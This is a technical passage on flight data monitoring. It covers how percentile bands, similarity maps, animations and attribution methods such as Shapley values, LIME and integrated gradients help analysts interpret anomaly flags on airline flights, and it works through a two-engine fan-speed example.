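The middle of a band can also be a path that nobody flew. Zhao and colleagues found three normal kinds of take-off among the 777 flights. Two went straight ahead, one of them with heavier aircraft and more power. The third turned after the initial climb, with aircraft heavier than those in the lightest group. They drew a band for each group in its own colour so readers could see which pattern a flight was closest to. A single band would have covered both straight and turning departures, and a partial turn that matched neither pattern could have fallen inside it.

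### Idle thrust at 20,000 feet and at 500 feet

Early in a descent, the crew usually wants idle thrust because the aircraft has height to lose and gliding down at low power saves fuel. On a chart of that phase, most of the band of normal flights sits near idle, and a flight that kept the power up would stand out.

At 500 feet, an aircraft on a normal path is about 40 seconds from touchdown. The procedure that Das and colleagues cite calls for engines above idle throughout the final approach, so that the crew can adjust power at once. A jet engine needs several seconds to accelerate from idle, while the aircraft keeps sinking at about 12 feet per second. The same idle reading therefore indicates a loss of safety margin at this height.

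The software has to recalculate the bands at every point along the axis. If it pooled thrust values from the whole descent, idle would be one of the most common values and the reading at 500 feet would fall inside the band. Marking the airline's own limits on the chart also helps. In one EOFDM example with a required height of 1,000 feet, an approach that becomes stable only between 500 and 750 feet counts as Level 2, and one that is still unstable at 500 feet counts as Level 3. A line at each of those heights would let the analyst see how late the crew stabilized the approach, which the bands alone don't show.

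Matching flights by phase and height is not always enough, because wind also affects what is normal. Nichanian and colleagues studied approaches to runway 07 at Tenerife South, where the headwind can rise by up to 40 knots in the last 3 miles because of a nearby volcano. A sudden rise in headwind increases airspeed and lift, which carries the aircraft above its path. In one group of flights, the headwind rose, airspeed climbed above target and the engines went to idle, all at around 500 feet. The low thrust is unusual compared with all approaches to the runway, but it is what crews normally do when they meet the same wind.

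Both comparisons are worth making, because the first shows that the flight was unusual and the second suggests that the crew reacted much as their colleagues did. The engines were still at idle close to the ground, so the airline may want to teach a better technique for this runway.

### How many parameters stray by chance

By definition, one ordinary flight in ten lies outside a 90% band at any point. With 20 parameters on the screen, an ordinary flight will therefore be outside the band on an average of two of them (20 × 0.1 = 2). But a red line outside a light blue band looks alarming, and an analyst who sees several may conclude that something was badly wrong.

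If the parameters were independent of each other, the chance that all 20 stayed inside at a given moment would be 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, which is about 0.12. An ordinary flight would therefore have at least one parameter outside its band 88% of the time. The chance of exactly *r* parameters outside follows from the binomial formula,

P(r) = 20! / (r! (20 − r)!) × 0.1^r × 0.9^(20 − r)

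which gives 27% for one, 29% for two, 19% for three and 9% for four. Five or more would be outside only 4% of the time. On these assumptions, two stray lines are no evidence of anything, and five deserve a look.

Real flight parameters are correlated. An aircraft that is too fast often also has low thrust and a low nose, so one event can push all three parameters outside their usual range. The average number outside is still two per flight, but they are concentrated in fewer flights. If all 20 parameters moved together, 10% of ordinary flights would have all 20 outside and the rest would have none. The 4% figure is therefore too low for real flights, and an analyst should not count speed, thrust and pitch as three separate pieces of evidence.

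These figures also apply to a single moment. Over a four-minute approach, nearly every flight will leave some band at some point, even though neighbouring seconds resemble each other. How far the line goes outside the band, and how long it stays there, is more informative than whether it crossed the edge.

The choice of charts makes the problem worse. Das and colleagues showed their reviewers each flight's most distinctive parameters, which is sensible because reviewers don't have time to look at all of them. But if software picks the five most extreme of 20 parameters, even an ordinary flight will look worrying. A simple check would be to put an ordinary flight through the same selection and show its charts next to those of the flagged flight.

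Wider bands reduce the false alarms, but their edges are less reliable. With bands from the 1st to the 99th percentile, the chance that at least one of 20 independent parameters falls outside its band drops to 33%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require each band to cover 99.7% of flights. In a reference set of 400, only about one flight would lie outside such a band, so the edges would depend on a few extreme flights that may themselves have been unsafe or badly recorded.

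### What the bands hide

Some flights stand out only when two measurements are plotted together. EOFDM plots the highest groundspeed of each approach against its highest pitch angle, and at least three flights lie far from the rest. The same flights do not stand out in separate histograms of speed and pitch.

The effect can be very strong when two parameters normally move together. Suppose take-off weight and thrust are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, so that heavier aircraft nearly always use more thrust. An aircraft 1.5 standard deviations lighter than average takes off with thrust 1.5 standard deviations above average. Both values are inside their 90% bands, which extend 1.64 standard deviations either side of the average. But the gap between them is 3 standard deviations, and across the fleet that gap has a standard deviation of only √(2 − 2 × 0.9), or about 0.45, so this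 flight's gap is nearly seven of those standard deviations from the average.

Zhao and colleagues found real take-offs roughly like this. In one, a fairly light 777 used power close to the top of the range for any group, then accelerated and climbed unusually fast. Another fitted the light group in most parameters but had the flap setting of a heavier group. The detector can catch such flights because it compares all the parameters at once. The analyst, looking at the charts one at a time, may see nothing wrong and could reasonably but mistakenly dismiss the flag. Scatter plots help, as does a band for a combination of parameters, such as thrust for a given weight, but someone has to know which combination to plot, and 20 parameters give 190 pairs to choose from.

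The band also fails to reveal bad habits that most crews share, because it moves to include them. Das and colleagues suggest a possible example. Some pilots hold the nose up too long after the main wheels touch down, which risks dropping the nosewheel hard. This practice is fairly common, though not acceptable.

An airline's flight operations expert noticed an odd shape in Zhao and colleagues' bands. In two of the three groups of take-offs, pitch and vertical speed had two peaks, which suggested that pilots tended to raise the nose, ease off and raise it again. No single flight in those groups would have stood out for doing so. Zhao and colleagues say it would take a deeper analysis to find out what caused the two peaks and whether training should change.

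This makes the bands worth reviewing without a flagged flight on top, perhaps once or twice a year. *CAD 739 Flight Data Monitoring* (2025), guidance from Hong Kong's Civil Aviation Department, says one benefit of FDM is that it helps define the buffer between normal and unacceptable operations. Percentile bands show only the normal side of that buffer, so the unacceptable side has to come from the flight manual, the airline's procedures or an expert, and it should be on the same chart.

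### Other ways to draw the comparison

Software can show one similar nominal flight instead of a band. Zhao and colleagues turn each take-off into a list of 810 numbers (nine parameters at 90 seconds each), and the same kind of list makes it easy to find the nominal flight closest to the flagged one. Its speed, thrust and flap values all come from one real flight, unlike the middle values of 20 separate bands, and a pilot can compare how the two flights unfolded. But any two flights differ in dozens of harmless ways, and the analyst can't tell from a single comparison which differences matter. Showing the five or ten nearest flights as thin grey lines would be a fair compromise.

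*How Data Science is creating safer skies through flight data monitoring*, by the vendor L3Harris, describes using a prediction as the reference. The company says its software learns typical behaviour from thousands of flights, predicts what an aircraft will do over the next few seconds or minutes, and treats a large deviation from the prediction as an anomaly. L3Harris also claims that the software can identify the parameters that are behaving strangely and save investigators significant time, but gives no test results for either claim. Unlike fixed bands, such a prediction would adapt to the flight's own weight and speed. However, if an aircraft is steadily too fast, the software may predict that it will stay too fast, and the comparison could then look normal.

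Mode timelines display autopilot and flap settings as rows of coloured bars along the same axis as the charts. They show the order of the crew's actions, which matters for cases like the recycled flight directors. But they usually show only the flagged flight, so a reader has to know the procedures to see that a bar is missing or out of place.

A ground track seen from above and a vertical profile seen from the side are the easiest displays to recognise, because pilots use similar pictures in the cockpit. Das and colleagues drew their maps and wind plots without bands, but an airline could add them.

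### A map of similar flights

Nichanian and colleagues used a self-organising map, which places similar flights near each other on a grid. They calculated the headwind as true airspeed minus groundspeed, then described each approach by how its headwind at each height differed from the headwind at the runway threshold.

The map is a 4 × 4 grid of cells, each holding a headwind profile. During training, the software takes one flight, finds the cell with the closest profile and moves that profile a little towards the flight's own. It moves the profiles of neighbouring cells by a smaller amount. After many repetitions, the cells hold 16 typical profiles, from a steady wind to a sharp rise near the ground, and adjacent cells tend to hold similar ones. An analyst can see at a glance which kind of approach a flight belongs to and open the thrust, speed and pitch charts for its cell.

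Nichanian and colleagues then chose three cells in which the headwind rose by at least 15 knots over a small drop in height. These cells contained 88 flights, whereas the airline's exceedance checks and manual analysis had found 27 affected by wind changes. They present this as evidence that the map can find flights that existing methods miss.

The borders between the map's cells are weak. The silhouette score, a common measure of grouping, compares each flight's average distance to its own group (*a*) with its average distance to the nearest other group (*b*), as (b − a) / max(a, b). A score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups. The map scored −0.007, so the average flight was about as close to a neighbouring group as to its own. The paper's summary describes the groups as well differentiated, but its discussion says the distance between them is not significant. The map did better at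 keeping similar flights near each other, with scores of 0.92 and 0.90 out of 1. A flight's region on the map is therefore informative, but its exact cell is partly arbitrary.

That affects the count of 88. The researchers left out a neighbouring cell with a mean rise of about 10 knots scattered between 900 and 200 feet, and individual flights in it may have met stronger wind than some of the 88. The map was used to find wind, but the exceedance checks were designed to find deviations, so they would not flag a flight whose crew handled the wind well. The 61 extra flights found with the map should therefore not be counted as missed hazards. Nichanian and colleagues value them as a way to learn from crews who coped.

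They also admit that they knew what they were looking for. The wind at Tenerife was already known, and they trained the map on headwind alone. At an airport with no known problem, someone would have to choose which of several hundred parameters to map, and a map of the wrong one would be useless even if it looked clear.

### Animation and the frames between the samples

A flagged flight can be shown as an animation of the aircraft or its instrument panel. *Animating the Data* (Adams, 2017) describes how animation, a tool once used by accident investigators, came to be used in routine flight analysis and pilot training. CAA guidance lists animation software as optional for an FDM programme.

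Campbell (2021), an investigator at Australia's transport safety bureau, writes in *Evaluating Computer Graphics Animations of Aircraft Accidents and Incidents* that animation helps people take in large amounts of data, puts events in order and links them to features on the ground. For a flight operations expert who has flown the approach many times, watching an animation may be quicker than reading 15 charts.

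Most of what the viewer sees was never recorded. Smooth motion takes at least 20 frames per second, but according to Campbell, flight recorders typically store values at rates between eight per second, for vertical acceleration, and one every 64 seconds, for fuel quantity. At 20 frames per second, the software has to fill in 19 of every 20 values for a parameter recorded once per second, and 1,279 of every 1,280 for fuel quantity.

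Software can fill the gaps between samples by holding the last value, drawing a straight line to the next one or smoothing over several, and Campbell says no single technique is always right. If an aircraft is cruising at 36,000 feet in two samples a second apart, it was surely at 36,000 feet in between, but the same assumption can be wrong for switches and modes. Campbell describes an Airbus with three flight control computers, one in charge at any time, whose recorder logged which one every four seconds. A plot that joined the values with lines appeared to show control passing from computer 1 to computer 2 and back to 1. The manufacturer explained that a computer can only report a fault while it is in charge, and from the recorded faults the investigators worked out that control had actually passed from 1 to 3 and then to 2. An animation made from the first plot would have shown the wrong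 computer in charge.

A smoothed track can nevertheless be more accurate than the raw record. One Boeing 737 recorded its latitude in steps of about 305 metres. At 200 knots, the aircraft took about three seconds to cross each step, so the raw track looked like a staircase. Campbell argues that leaving the track unsmoothed would have been unreasonable, because a heavy aircraft in controlled flight does not move in jerks.

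Analysts may also wrongly assume that the crew saw what an animated instrument panel shows. In one of Campbell's cases, the recorded exhaust temperature of an engine stayed at exactly 1,149°C for 1 minute and 46 seconds, probably because the recording system could not store a higher value. The real temperature was higher, and the pilots' gauge may have shown it. Some systems also insert a repeating pattern of false values when a sensor has no valid reading, as with airspeed and angle of attack before the aircraft is moving fast enough. This might explain some of the take-offs that Zhao and colleagues flagged for large negative angles of attack at the start of the run, although they consider several hardware and software causes.

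The flight path can drift as well. If the recorder holds no good position data, software may calculate the track from airspeed, heading and an estimate of the wind. In Campbell's example, a wind error of 5 knots moves the aircraft 4,300 metres over 28 minutes, enough to show it over the wrong valley on a map. Any cloud, haze or darkness in the picture also comes from a source other than the recorder, or from the animator. For the approaches whose safety depended on whether the crew could see the runway, a clear blue sky would imply, without evidence, that they could.

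Parameters may be updated less often than the stated sampling rate suggests. AIN's *NTSB concerned about FDR samplings* (2007) reports that US accident investigators found regional jets whose data units did not refresh the stream to the recorder as often as the rules required. On such an aircraft, a row of identical values might mean that the parameter did not change or that the data unit did not update it. EOFDM adds that significant information can be lost when a parameter changes about as quickly as the recorder samples it, or more quickly. No plotting method can recover that information.

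Campbell's checklist for viewers covers who made the animation and why, what they assumed between samples, how they synchronised different sources, whether they cut anything out, and where the weather came from. An accident inquiry can answer these questions in a written report, but an analyst with 30 flags to review this month cannot, so the software should answer some of them. It could mark the recorded samples as dots on every chart, grey out an instrument between readings when its value is a guess, and leave the sky blank unless someone has supplied weather data.

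## How does software work out which parameters caused the flag?

An analyst has time for only a few charts per flight, so software has to choose which of 50 or more parameters to show first. It usually does this by attribution, which divides the anomaly score among the parameters, or among the parameters at different moments. Some scores are sums, so the software can simply read off the terms. For others, it runs the detector on many altered copies of the flight and measures how the score changes.

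A small example makes the methods easier to compare. A twin-engine aircraft records the speed of the large fan at the front of each engine. Crews nearly always set both engines alike, so the two fan speeds have a correlation of 0.9 across the reference set. On the flagged flight, engine 1's fan is 1.5 standard deviations faster than average and engine 2's is 1.5 slower. Each reading is inside its 90% band, so neither looks unusual on its own chart. The anomaly is the difference between the two speeds, and a good explanation would show the analyst that difference.

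### Distances between flights

Das and colleagues describe ClusterAD as putting all the readings from a flight phase into a single list. The squared distance between two flights is the sum of (x − c)² over every parameter at every second, where x is the flagged flight's value and c is the other flight's. A parameter's share of that distance is the sum of its own terms.

Someone has to choose the flight c, because ClusterAD looks for crowded regions and does not define a centre for them. If c is the average flight, each engine adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the flagged flight's score, for a total of 4.5. But an ordinary flight with both fans 1.5 standard deviations fast would also score 4.5. If c is the nearest ordinary flight, that second flight scores close to zero, because many others have two fast fans, while the flagged flight still scores about 4.5.

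Squaring gives large deviations a lot of weight. A sensor stuck 10 standard deviations from its usual value adds 100 to the score every second, about as much as 44 parameters that are each 1.5 standard deviations off. If one parameter accounts for nearly the whole score, the analyst should check that parameter's sensor first.

The Mahalanobis distance also takes correlation into account. For two parameters, measured in standard deviations from average and with correlation ρ, its square is

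(x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

The flagged flight scores (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19 = 45. The flight with two fast fans scores only 2.4, because its middle term is negative. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, cite a common cut-off of about 7.4 for two parameters, so this detector finds the disagreement easily. But the middle term contains both fan speeds, and the formula does not show which engine it should be assigned to.

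### Similarities in MKAD

Das, Matthews and colleagues (2010), in *Multiple Kernel Learning for Heterogeneous Anomaly Detection*, ran MKAD on about 2,500 of a US regional airline's flights, all of which landed on the same runway. MKAD scores the similarity of any two flights from 0 to 1 by averaging its two kernels.

The switch kernel compares two flights by listing the order in which each crew moved the flaps, landing gear and ground spoilers. It finds the longest series of actions that occurs in the same order on both flights, and divides its length by the square root of the product of the two lists' lengths. If crews usually select flaps 10°, gear down, flaps 20° and flaps 45°, and the flagged crew lowered the gear first, three of the four actions still match, so the similarity is 3 / √(4 × 4) = 0.75. Ignoring either the gear or the first flap setting leaves the same number of matching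 actions, so the kernel cannot show whether the gear was early or flaps 10° was late.

The continuous kernel averages each parameter over short windows and replaces each average with one of ten letters, from very low to very high. It compares the letters for one parameter at a time and then averages the results over all 39 parameters.

A flight's score is a weighted sum of its similarities to certain training flights, minus a constant. Every step is a sum or an average, so software can split the score exactly into a switch part and a continuous part, then split the continuous part into one term per parameter. In the 2010 study, Das and colleagues used this split to sort 227 flagged flights. Switches accounted for 19 of them, continuous parameters for 94, and a combination of the two for 114. They then plotted the parameters that contributed most.

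One flight in the "both" group was unusually fast at 2,500 feet, and its crew had lowered the gear before the flaps. MKAD had only added up these two oddities; the domain expert connected them by suggesting that the pilot was using the drag of the gear to slow down. Only 1% of the flights had the gear down before the first flap setting, but the expert considered this order acceptable. Most of the 19 switch anomalies were also rare but not operationally significant.

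On another flight, the plots showed large swings in drift angle, control movements and sideways acceleration. The expert suspected wind, and the wind record showed gusts of up to 70 miles per hour. Wind was not an input to MKAD, so attribution could identify only the wind's effects.

*Detecting Behavioral and Structural Anomalies in MediaCloud Applications* (2014), a paper on cloud computing, gives the general condition for splits like this. The kernel must be "sum-decomposable", meaning that it is equivalent to a sum of kernels that each act on a single input. Such a kernel makes attribution easy, but it also makes the detector miss a disagreement between the two engines. If fast and slow fan speeds are equally rare, a score that adds a separate term for each fan will be the same whether the engines disagree or both run fast. MKAD's continuous kernel has this weakness.

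### Reconstruction errors in NASA's autoencoder

An autoencoder's score is a sum of squared errors, so software can total the errors by parameter to rank the parameters, or by second to find when the errors were largest. NASA's convolutional variational autoencoder (CVAE) is a well-documented example. Memarzadeh, Matthews and colleagues tested it on the first 60 seconds of take-offs, looking for dangerous drops in airspeed (*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Flight Data Using Convolutional Variational Auto-Encoder*, 2020).

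CVAE sorts the parameters into five groups: roll, altitude, pitch, speed and yaw. Each group has its own encoder, which passes short filters along the time axis to pick up local patterns. CVAE combines the encoders' outputs into one small set of numbers, called the code, and five decoders each rebuild one group from it.

How useful the errors are for explaining a flag depends on a setting called β, which controls how strongly training pulls the codes towards a standard bell curve. In a test on airspeed alone, CVAE with a β of 0.001 reconstructed even the anomalous take-offs well, so there was little error to attribute to any parameter. With a β of 0.5, the anomalies had large errors and detection improved considerably. But normal and anomalous flights, which were clearly separate on a map of the codes at the lower β, were mixed together at the higher one. An airline that uses reconstruction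 error to explain flags may therefore lose a map that separates normal flights from anomalous ones.

*Anomaly Detection in Flight Operational Data Using Deep Learning* (Memarzadeh, Matthews and Weckler) describes a later version that reads radar tracks over the last 20 nautical miles before landing. If a flight's error is more than a set number of standard deviations above average, the software produces a report with the score and the variables. In two examples from 2023, a possible short turn onto final approach at Philadelphia scored 340.7, and a possible misalignment with the runway at Denver scored 344.1. Because the scores are almost the same, an analyst would need the variables to tell the two events apart.

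The simplest possible autoencoder for the two engines would compress their fan speeds into the average and reconstruct both fans at that value. The average of 1.5 and −1.5 is 0, so each engine has a squared error of 2.25 and the total is 4.5. On ordinary flights the average total is only 0.1, because the fans rarely differ by much. The autoencoder therefore detects the disagreement, but it lists equal errors for the two engines, and the analyst still has to work out why.

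### What a forecast got wrong

Another kind of detector predicts the next part of the flight and measures how far off the prediction was. In *On the Exploration of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Anomaly Detection* (2024), researchers at the MITRE Corporation trained a neural network on normal arrivals of one wide-body aircraft type at one US airport. Its inputs included the aircraft's track, the runway and the wind. The network uses 320 seconds of flight to forecast speed or altitude over the next 40 seconds, then moves forward 5 seconds and repeats. The error of each forecast is the square root of the average squared difference between the forecast and recorded values.

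MITRE tested the errors on unstable approaches, using the forecasts made 130 seconds before touchdown.

| Rule for flagging | Unstable approaches caught | Normal flights flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Speed error above 5.15 | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| Altitude error above 64 | 33.3% | 7.0% |
| Either of the above | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Either, with limits of 5.85 and 85 | 45.5% | 7.0% |

The first three rows imply that about 24% of unstable approaches exceeded only the speed limit, 18% only the altitude limit and 15% both. Most of the approaches caught therefore exceeded just one limit, so the analyst could tell from the residuals which chart to open first. The researchers chose the moment and the limits after looking at the test flights, so the detection rates would probably be lower on new flights.

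A residual shows which quantity the network failed to forecast, which may not be the one that went wrong. If the crew extended the flaps late, the error might appear in speed, and flap position was not among the inputs. The network also ranks its inputs by importance, but it does so across all normal test flights together, so the ranking could not explain an individual flag. The ranking did help the researchers drop four inputs and slightly improve the speed forecasts. They left identifying precursors automatically to future work.

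Forecasts do have an advantage in the two-engine example. A model that predicts engine 2's fan speed from engine 1's would give 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, but the actual value is −1.5. That error is about 6.5 times the model's usual error of √0.19, or 0.44. Software could report that engine 2 is much slower than engine 1's speed would suggest, which is close to what the analyst needs to know. However, predicting engine 1 from engine 2 gives an equally large error, so the residual cannot show which engine is at fault.

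*Flight data anomaly detection and diagnosis with variable association change* uses a neural network that learns how variables relate on normal flights. The network then learns the faulty relationship from the anomalies it detects and locates the change. The method outperformed existing detection and diagnosis methods on simulated and real flight data.

### The Shapley value

When a score has terms that belong to several parameters at once, some rule has to share them out. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the parameters, and the payoff v(S) is the score the flight would get if only the parameters in group S kept their recorded values. The others take values from a baseline, such as the average flight. A parameter's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score over all the orders in which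 the parameters could return to their recorded values:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of parameters that excludes j. Here p is the total number of parameters and |S| is the number in the group. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before j, and the second is what j adds at that point.

The software can restore the two engines' recorded values in only two orders. If it restores engine 1 first, while engine 2 is still at its average, the squared Mahalanobis distance rises from 0 to 11.8. If it restores engine 1 second, the squared distance rises from 11.8 to 45, an increase of 33.2. Engine 1's share is the average of the two increases, 22.5, and engine 2's share is the same.

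As Mayrhofer and Filzmoser explain, this is the only division in which the shares add up to the score, parameters with identical effects get equal shares, and a parameter whose effect is at least as large in every group never gets a smaller share. These properties are sensible, but they don't ensure that the shares reveal a relationship between parameters. "Engine 1: 22.5, engine 2: 22.5" would also fit a flight on which two unrelated parameters were each 4.7 standard deviations from average.

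An extension of the Shapley value solves this problem for pairs. Each engine scores 11.8 when it alone departs from average, and the remaining 21.3 of the 45 arises only when both do. In Mayrhofer and Filzmoser's table of pairwise contributions, this amount appears once for each engine and the engines' own entries fall to 1.2 each, so 42.6 of the 45 goes to the pair. An analyst who saw that table would know to plot one fan speed against the other. With 50 parameters the table has 1,225 pairs, so the software would have to pick out the largest.

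Engine 1 scores only 2.25 when considered alone, compared with 11.8 here, because the calculation sets engine 2 to average instead of removing it, and a fast engine 1 next to an average engine 2 is already a mismatch. Setting a parameter to its average is equivalent to leaving it out only if the parameters are uncorrelated, though Mayrhofer and Filzmoser treat the two as equivalent. The alternative is to give engine 2 the speed expected from engine 1's, which is 1.35. Engine 1 then adds 2.25 if it goes first and 42.75 if it goes second, and the average is again 22.5. The two methods agree here only because the example is symmetrical.

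### LIME and integrated gradients

*Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?* (2026) names two common methods for explaining models of flight data, SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations). SHAP is a family of techniques for estimating Shapley values.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the flight, scores them, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to copies that resemble the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. Near the flagged flight, the squared Mahalanobis distance rises by about 3 if engine 1 speeds up by 0.1 standard deviations, and falls by about 3 if engine 2 does. The opposite signs are a clue that the engines differ too much. But the coefficients describe how small changes would affect the score, so they do not add up to 45. They also depend on how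 much the altered copies differ from the original.

Integrated gradients start from a baseline flight b and move in a straight line to the flagged flight x. At each step the software calculates the gradient, which is how fast the score F would change with each input, and averages these gradients along the way:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × average of ∂F/∂xⱼ along the path from b to x

For engine 1, the gradient grows steadily from 0 at the average flight to 30 at the flagged one, so its average is 15 and the attribution is 1.5 × 15 = 22.5. Engine 2 has the same attribution. Unlike LIME's coefficients, the attributions add up to the difference in score between the two flights.

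*A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (2022) compared integrated gradients with SHAP and LIME on labelled anomalies from a building's climate controls and an aircraft's flight recordings. Integrated gradients had the lowest attribution error on both datasets, possibly because it traced a path from each anomaly to the nearest normal example. How best to test attributions depends partly on who supplied the labels.

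### The cost on a full recording

Suppose a detector takes 10 milliseconds to score an approach with 12,000 readings (50 parameters over 240 seconds). Whether an explanation is practical then depends on how many times the detector has to run.

| Method | Runs of the detector | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading off the terms of a sum | 1 | 0.01 seconds |
| Integrated gradients, 100 steps | 100, each with a gradient | A few seconds |
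| LIME, 5,000 altered copies | 5,000 | 50 seconds |
| Shapley values for 50 parameters, 200 random orders | 10,000 | Under 2 minutes |
| Shapley values for 12,000 readings, 200 random orders | 2.4 million | Nearly 7 hours |
| Exact Shapley values for 50 parameters | 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵ | 360,000 years |

An airline with 30 flags a month can run everything in the table except the last row, and perhaps the one above it. Sampling gives slightly different answers on each run, so close rankings may change. LIME also cannot reliably estimate 12,000 separate coefficients from 5,000 copies. Altering a whole parameter at once, or ten seconds of it, is better, though it makes the explanation less precise.

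Integrated gradients take about the same amount of computation however many readings there are, but they need a detector whose score changes smoothly, such as an autoencoder. MKAD counts matching letters and switch actions, so a small change in speed usually leaves its score unchanged and the gradient is zero.

For the squared Mahalanobis distance, Mayrhofer and Filzmoser prove that the huge sum in the Shapley formula reduces to

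φⱼ = (xⱼ − μⱼ) × Σ (xₖ − μₖ) ωⱼₖ

Here μ is the average, ω comes from the inverse of the covariance matrix (the table of how parameters vary together), and the sum runs over all the parameters k. The computation for each parameter grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. But the matrix has no inverse if there are more readings than flights, so the formula can't be used on 12,000 readings with a reference set of 400 flights. *Robust covariance estimation and explainable outlier detection for matrix-valued data* (2024) extends the approach to data arranged in a table, which suits a flight with parameters in rows and seconds in columns. Separate matrices for the 50 parameters and the 240 seconds would be far smaller than a single matrix for all 12,000 readings.

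### One flight, several rankings

The choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of method. Suppose the flagged aircraft was heavy, and the analyst now compares it only with other heavy flights, whose fans usually run 1.5 standard deviations faster. If the spread and correlation stay the same, engine 1 is now exactly average and engine 2 is 3 standard deviations slow, although the recording has not changed.

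| Method | Engine 1 / engine 2, against all flights | Engine 1 / engine 2, against heavy flights |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from the average flight | 2.25 / 2.25 | 0 / 9 |
| Autoencoder that keeps only the average | 2.25 / 2.25 | 2.25 / 2.25 |
| Shapley value, average flight as baseline | 22.5 / 22.5 | 0 / 47.4 |
| Integrated gradients, nearest ordinary flight as baseline | 22.5 / 22.5 | 20.1 / 24.9 |

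When the flight is compared with a reference set of heavy flights, the Shapley value attributes the flag to engine 2 alone, but if the aircraft had been light, the same calculation would have attributed it to engine 1 alone. A reference set that ignores weight could therefore send a maintenance engineer to the wrong engine, so the software should name the reference set next to the ranking.

In the autoencoder's row, engine 1 has the same error as engine 2, even though engine 1 is normal for a heavy aircraft. Engine 2's low speed pulled the average down, so the autoencoder reconstructed engine 1's fan too slow and engine 2's too fast. Real autoencoders have a richer code, but parameters still share it, so an error in one can spread to others. With four engines, the toy version puts 75% of the error on the slow engine, because one slow fan moves the average less.

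*Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) describes a method by Antwarg and colleagues that relates the parameters with large errors to the inputs that matter most to the anomaly. For the heavy aircraft, software could look for the input that produced engine 1's error. Setting engine 2's reading to its average removes that error, while setting engine 1's reading to its average changes nothing because it is already average. The Shapley value therefore assigns all of engine 1's error to engine 2's reading.

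Correlated parameters can also distort a ranking by splitting credit between them. Suppose high airspeed adds 10 to a score and a steep descent adds 6, so airspeed ranks first. If the recorder stores airspeed from three sensors and the detector uses them equally, each gets about 3.3 and descent rate moves to the top. Grouping parameters that measure the same thing before dividing the score would prevent this.

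A parameter can get credit even when the detector ignores it. For example, a detector's score might equal engine 1's fan speed and ignore engine 2's. On a flight with both fans at 1.5, a Shapley calculation that fills in missing values from correlations gives engine 1 a share of 0.825 and engine 2 a share of 0.675, because knowing engine 2's speed helps to predict engine 1's. Filling in averages instead gives engine 2 nothing, but it makes the detector score combinations of fan speeds that real aircraft hardly ever produce. Averages are better for finding out what the detector used, but an analyst who wants to know which readings carry information about the anomaly may prefer correlations.

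*Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023) raises a further objection to using LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients with forecasts. It calls them "deviation-agnostic" because their explanations do not depend on how far the observed value was from the prediction. If a model forecasts 140 knots and the aircraft flies at 155, these methods explain why the forecast was 140, and they would give the same explanation if the aircraft had flown at 140. Explaining the difference between the recorded and forecast speeds does not help, because the recorded speed is a constant that cancels out when the methods compare two versions of the inputs. Explaining the squared error avoids the cancellation, but the result still depends on the baseline.

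Choosing the baseline more carefully can make SHAP's attributions more stable. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* uses reference data relevant to the anomaly's context. For flight data, this would mean using the same matched reference set for both the attributions and the percentile bands, so that the ranking and the charts do not contradict each other.

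### From SHAP rankings to readable rules

Flight researchers have mostly used SHAP to find which inputs matter across many flights. *A Fuzzy-Enhanced Explainable AI Framework for Flight Continuous Descent Operations Classification* (Noroozi, Sethunge and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of turbulence near airports in which the altitude and strength of wind shear mattered most. Studies of hard landings often use attention weights or activation maps instead, which can also identify moments in the flight.

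Noroozi and colleagues use SHAP as a step towards rules written in words. They studied continuous descents, in which an aircraft saves fuel and makes less noise by descending at near-idle power with little or no level flight. Their data are the broadcast positions of 1,094 arrivals at Doha and the weather. None of these flights were flagged, but an FDM team could try the same procedure on flagged flights.

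A CatBoost model, which combines many decision trees, was first trained on 29 features of each arrival to predict whether fewer than 30% of the segments of a descent met the standard for a continuous descent. It was right 92.2% of the time. According to SHAP, three features were by far the most important: the average descent rate, the number of segments and the average change of heading between segments.

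The researchers then divided each feature into three fuzzy sets, such as "low", "medium" and "high". A value can belong partly to two fuzzy sets, but the software kept only the set that fitted best. Each training flight produced one rule, and 14 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. One rule is, in effect, that adherence is not low if the descent rate is medium, the segments are few and the heading changes are moderate. These readable rules were right 90.5% of the time, almost as often as CatBoost with the same three features (90.8%).

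The rules are less informative than they look. Adherence is the number of compliant segments divided by the total number of segments, so one of the top three features is used to define the outcome. The rules are also derived from the flights' labels rather than CatBoost's predictions, so they are a second model that could replace CatBoost, not an explanation of what it did.

Words like "low" can hide problems with the numbers behind them. The paper defines a "low" descent rate as anything below 0.026 feet per nautical mile, but an aircraft on a normal 3-degree path loses about 318 feet per nautical mile. The figure is presumably a slope, equivalent to about 1.5 degrees. A pilot could check that angle against experience, which isn't possible with the word "low" alone.

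Two other rules both cover arrivals with a low descent rate and few segments, and differ only in heading. Straight arrivals have low adherence, but arrivals with moderate turns do not. At Doha, controllers and the shape of the arrival routes influence both the turns and the descent, so this pattern is not a reason to turn more.

Rules can still describe a disagreement between engines, which a list of shares cannot. Any analyst would understand "Engine 1's fan is fast and engine 2's is slow." To write that rule, the software would need to select both fan speeds based on the flagged flight itself. A ranking averaged over all flights, like the one from Doha, would probably leave them out because engines so rarely disagree.

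## How do models point to the moment a flight began to go wrong?

A ranking of parameters helps an analyst choose which charts to open, but not where on them to look. In the fast landing that Das and colleagues' reviewers reconstructed, airspeed would probably rank high, but the trouble seems to have begun earlier, while the aircraft was slow. To prevent a repeat, an airline has to brief crews about that earlier moment.

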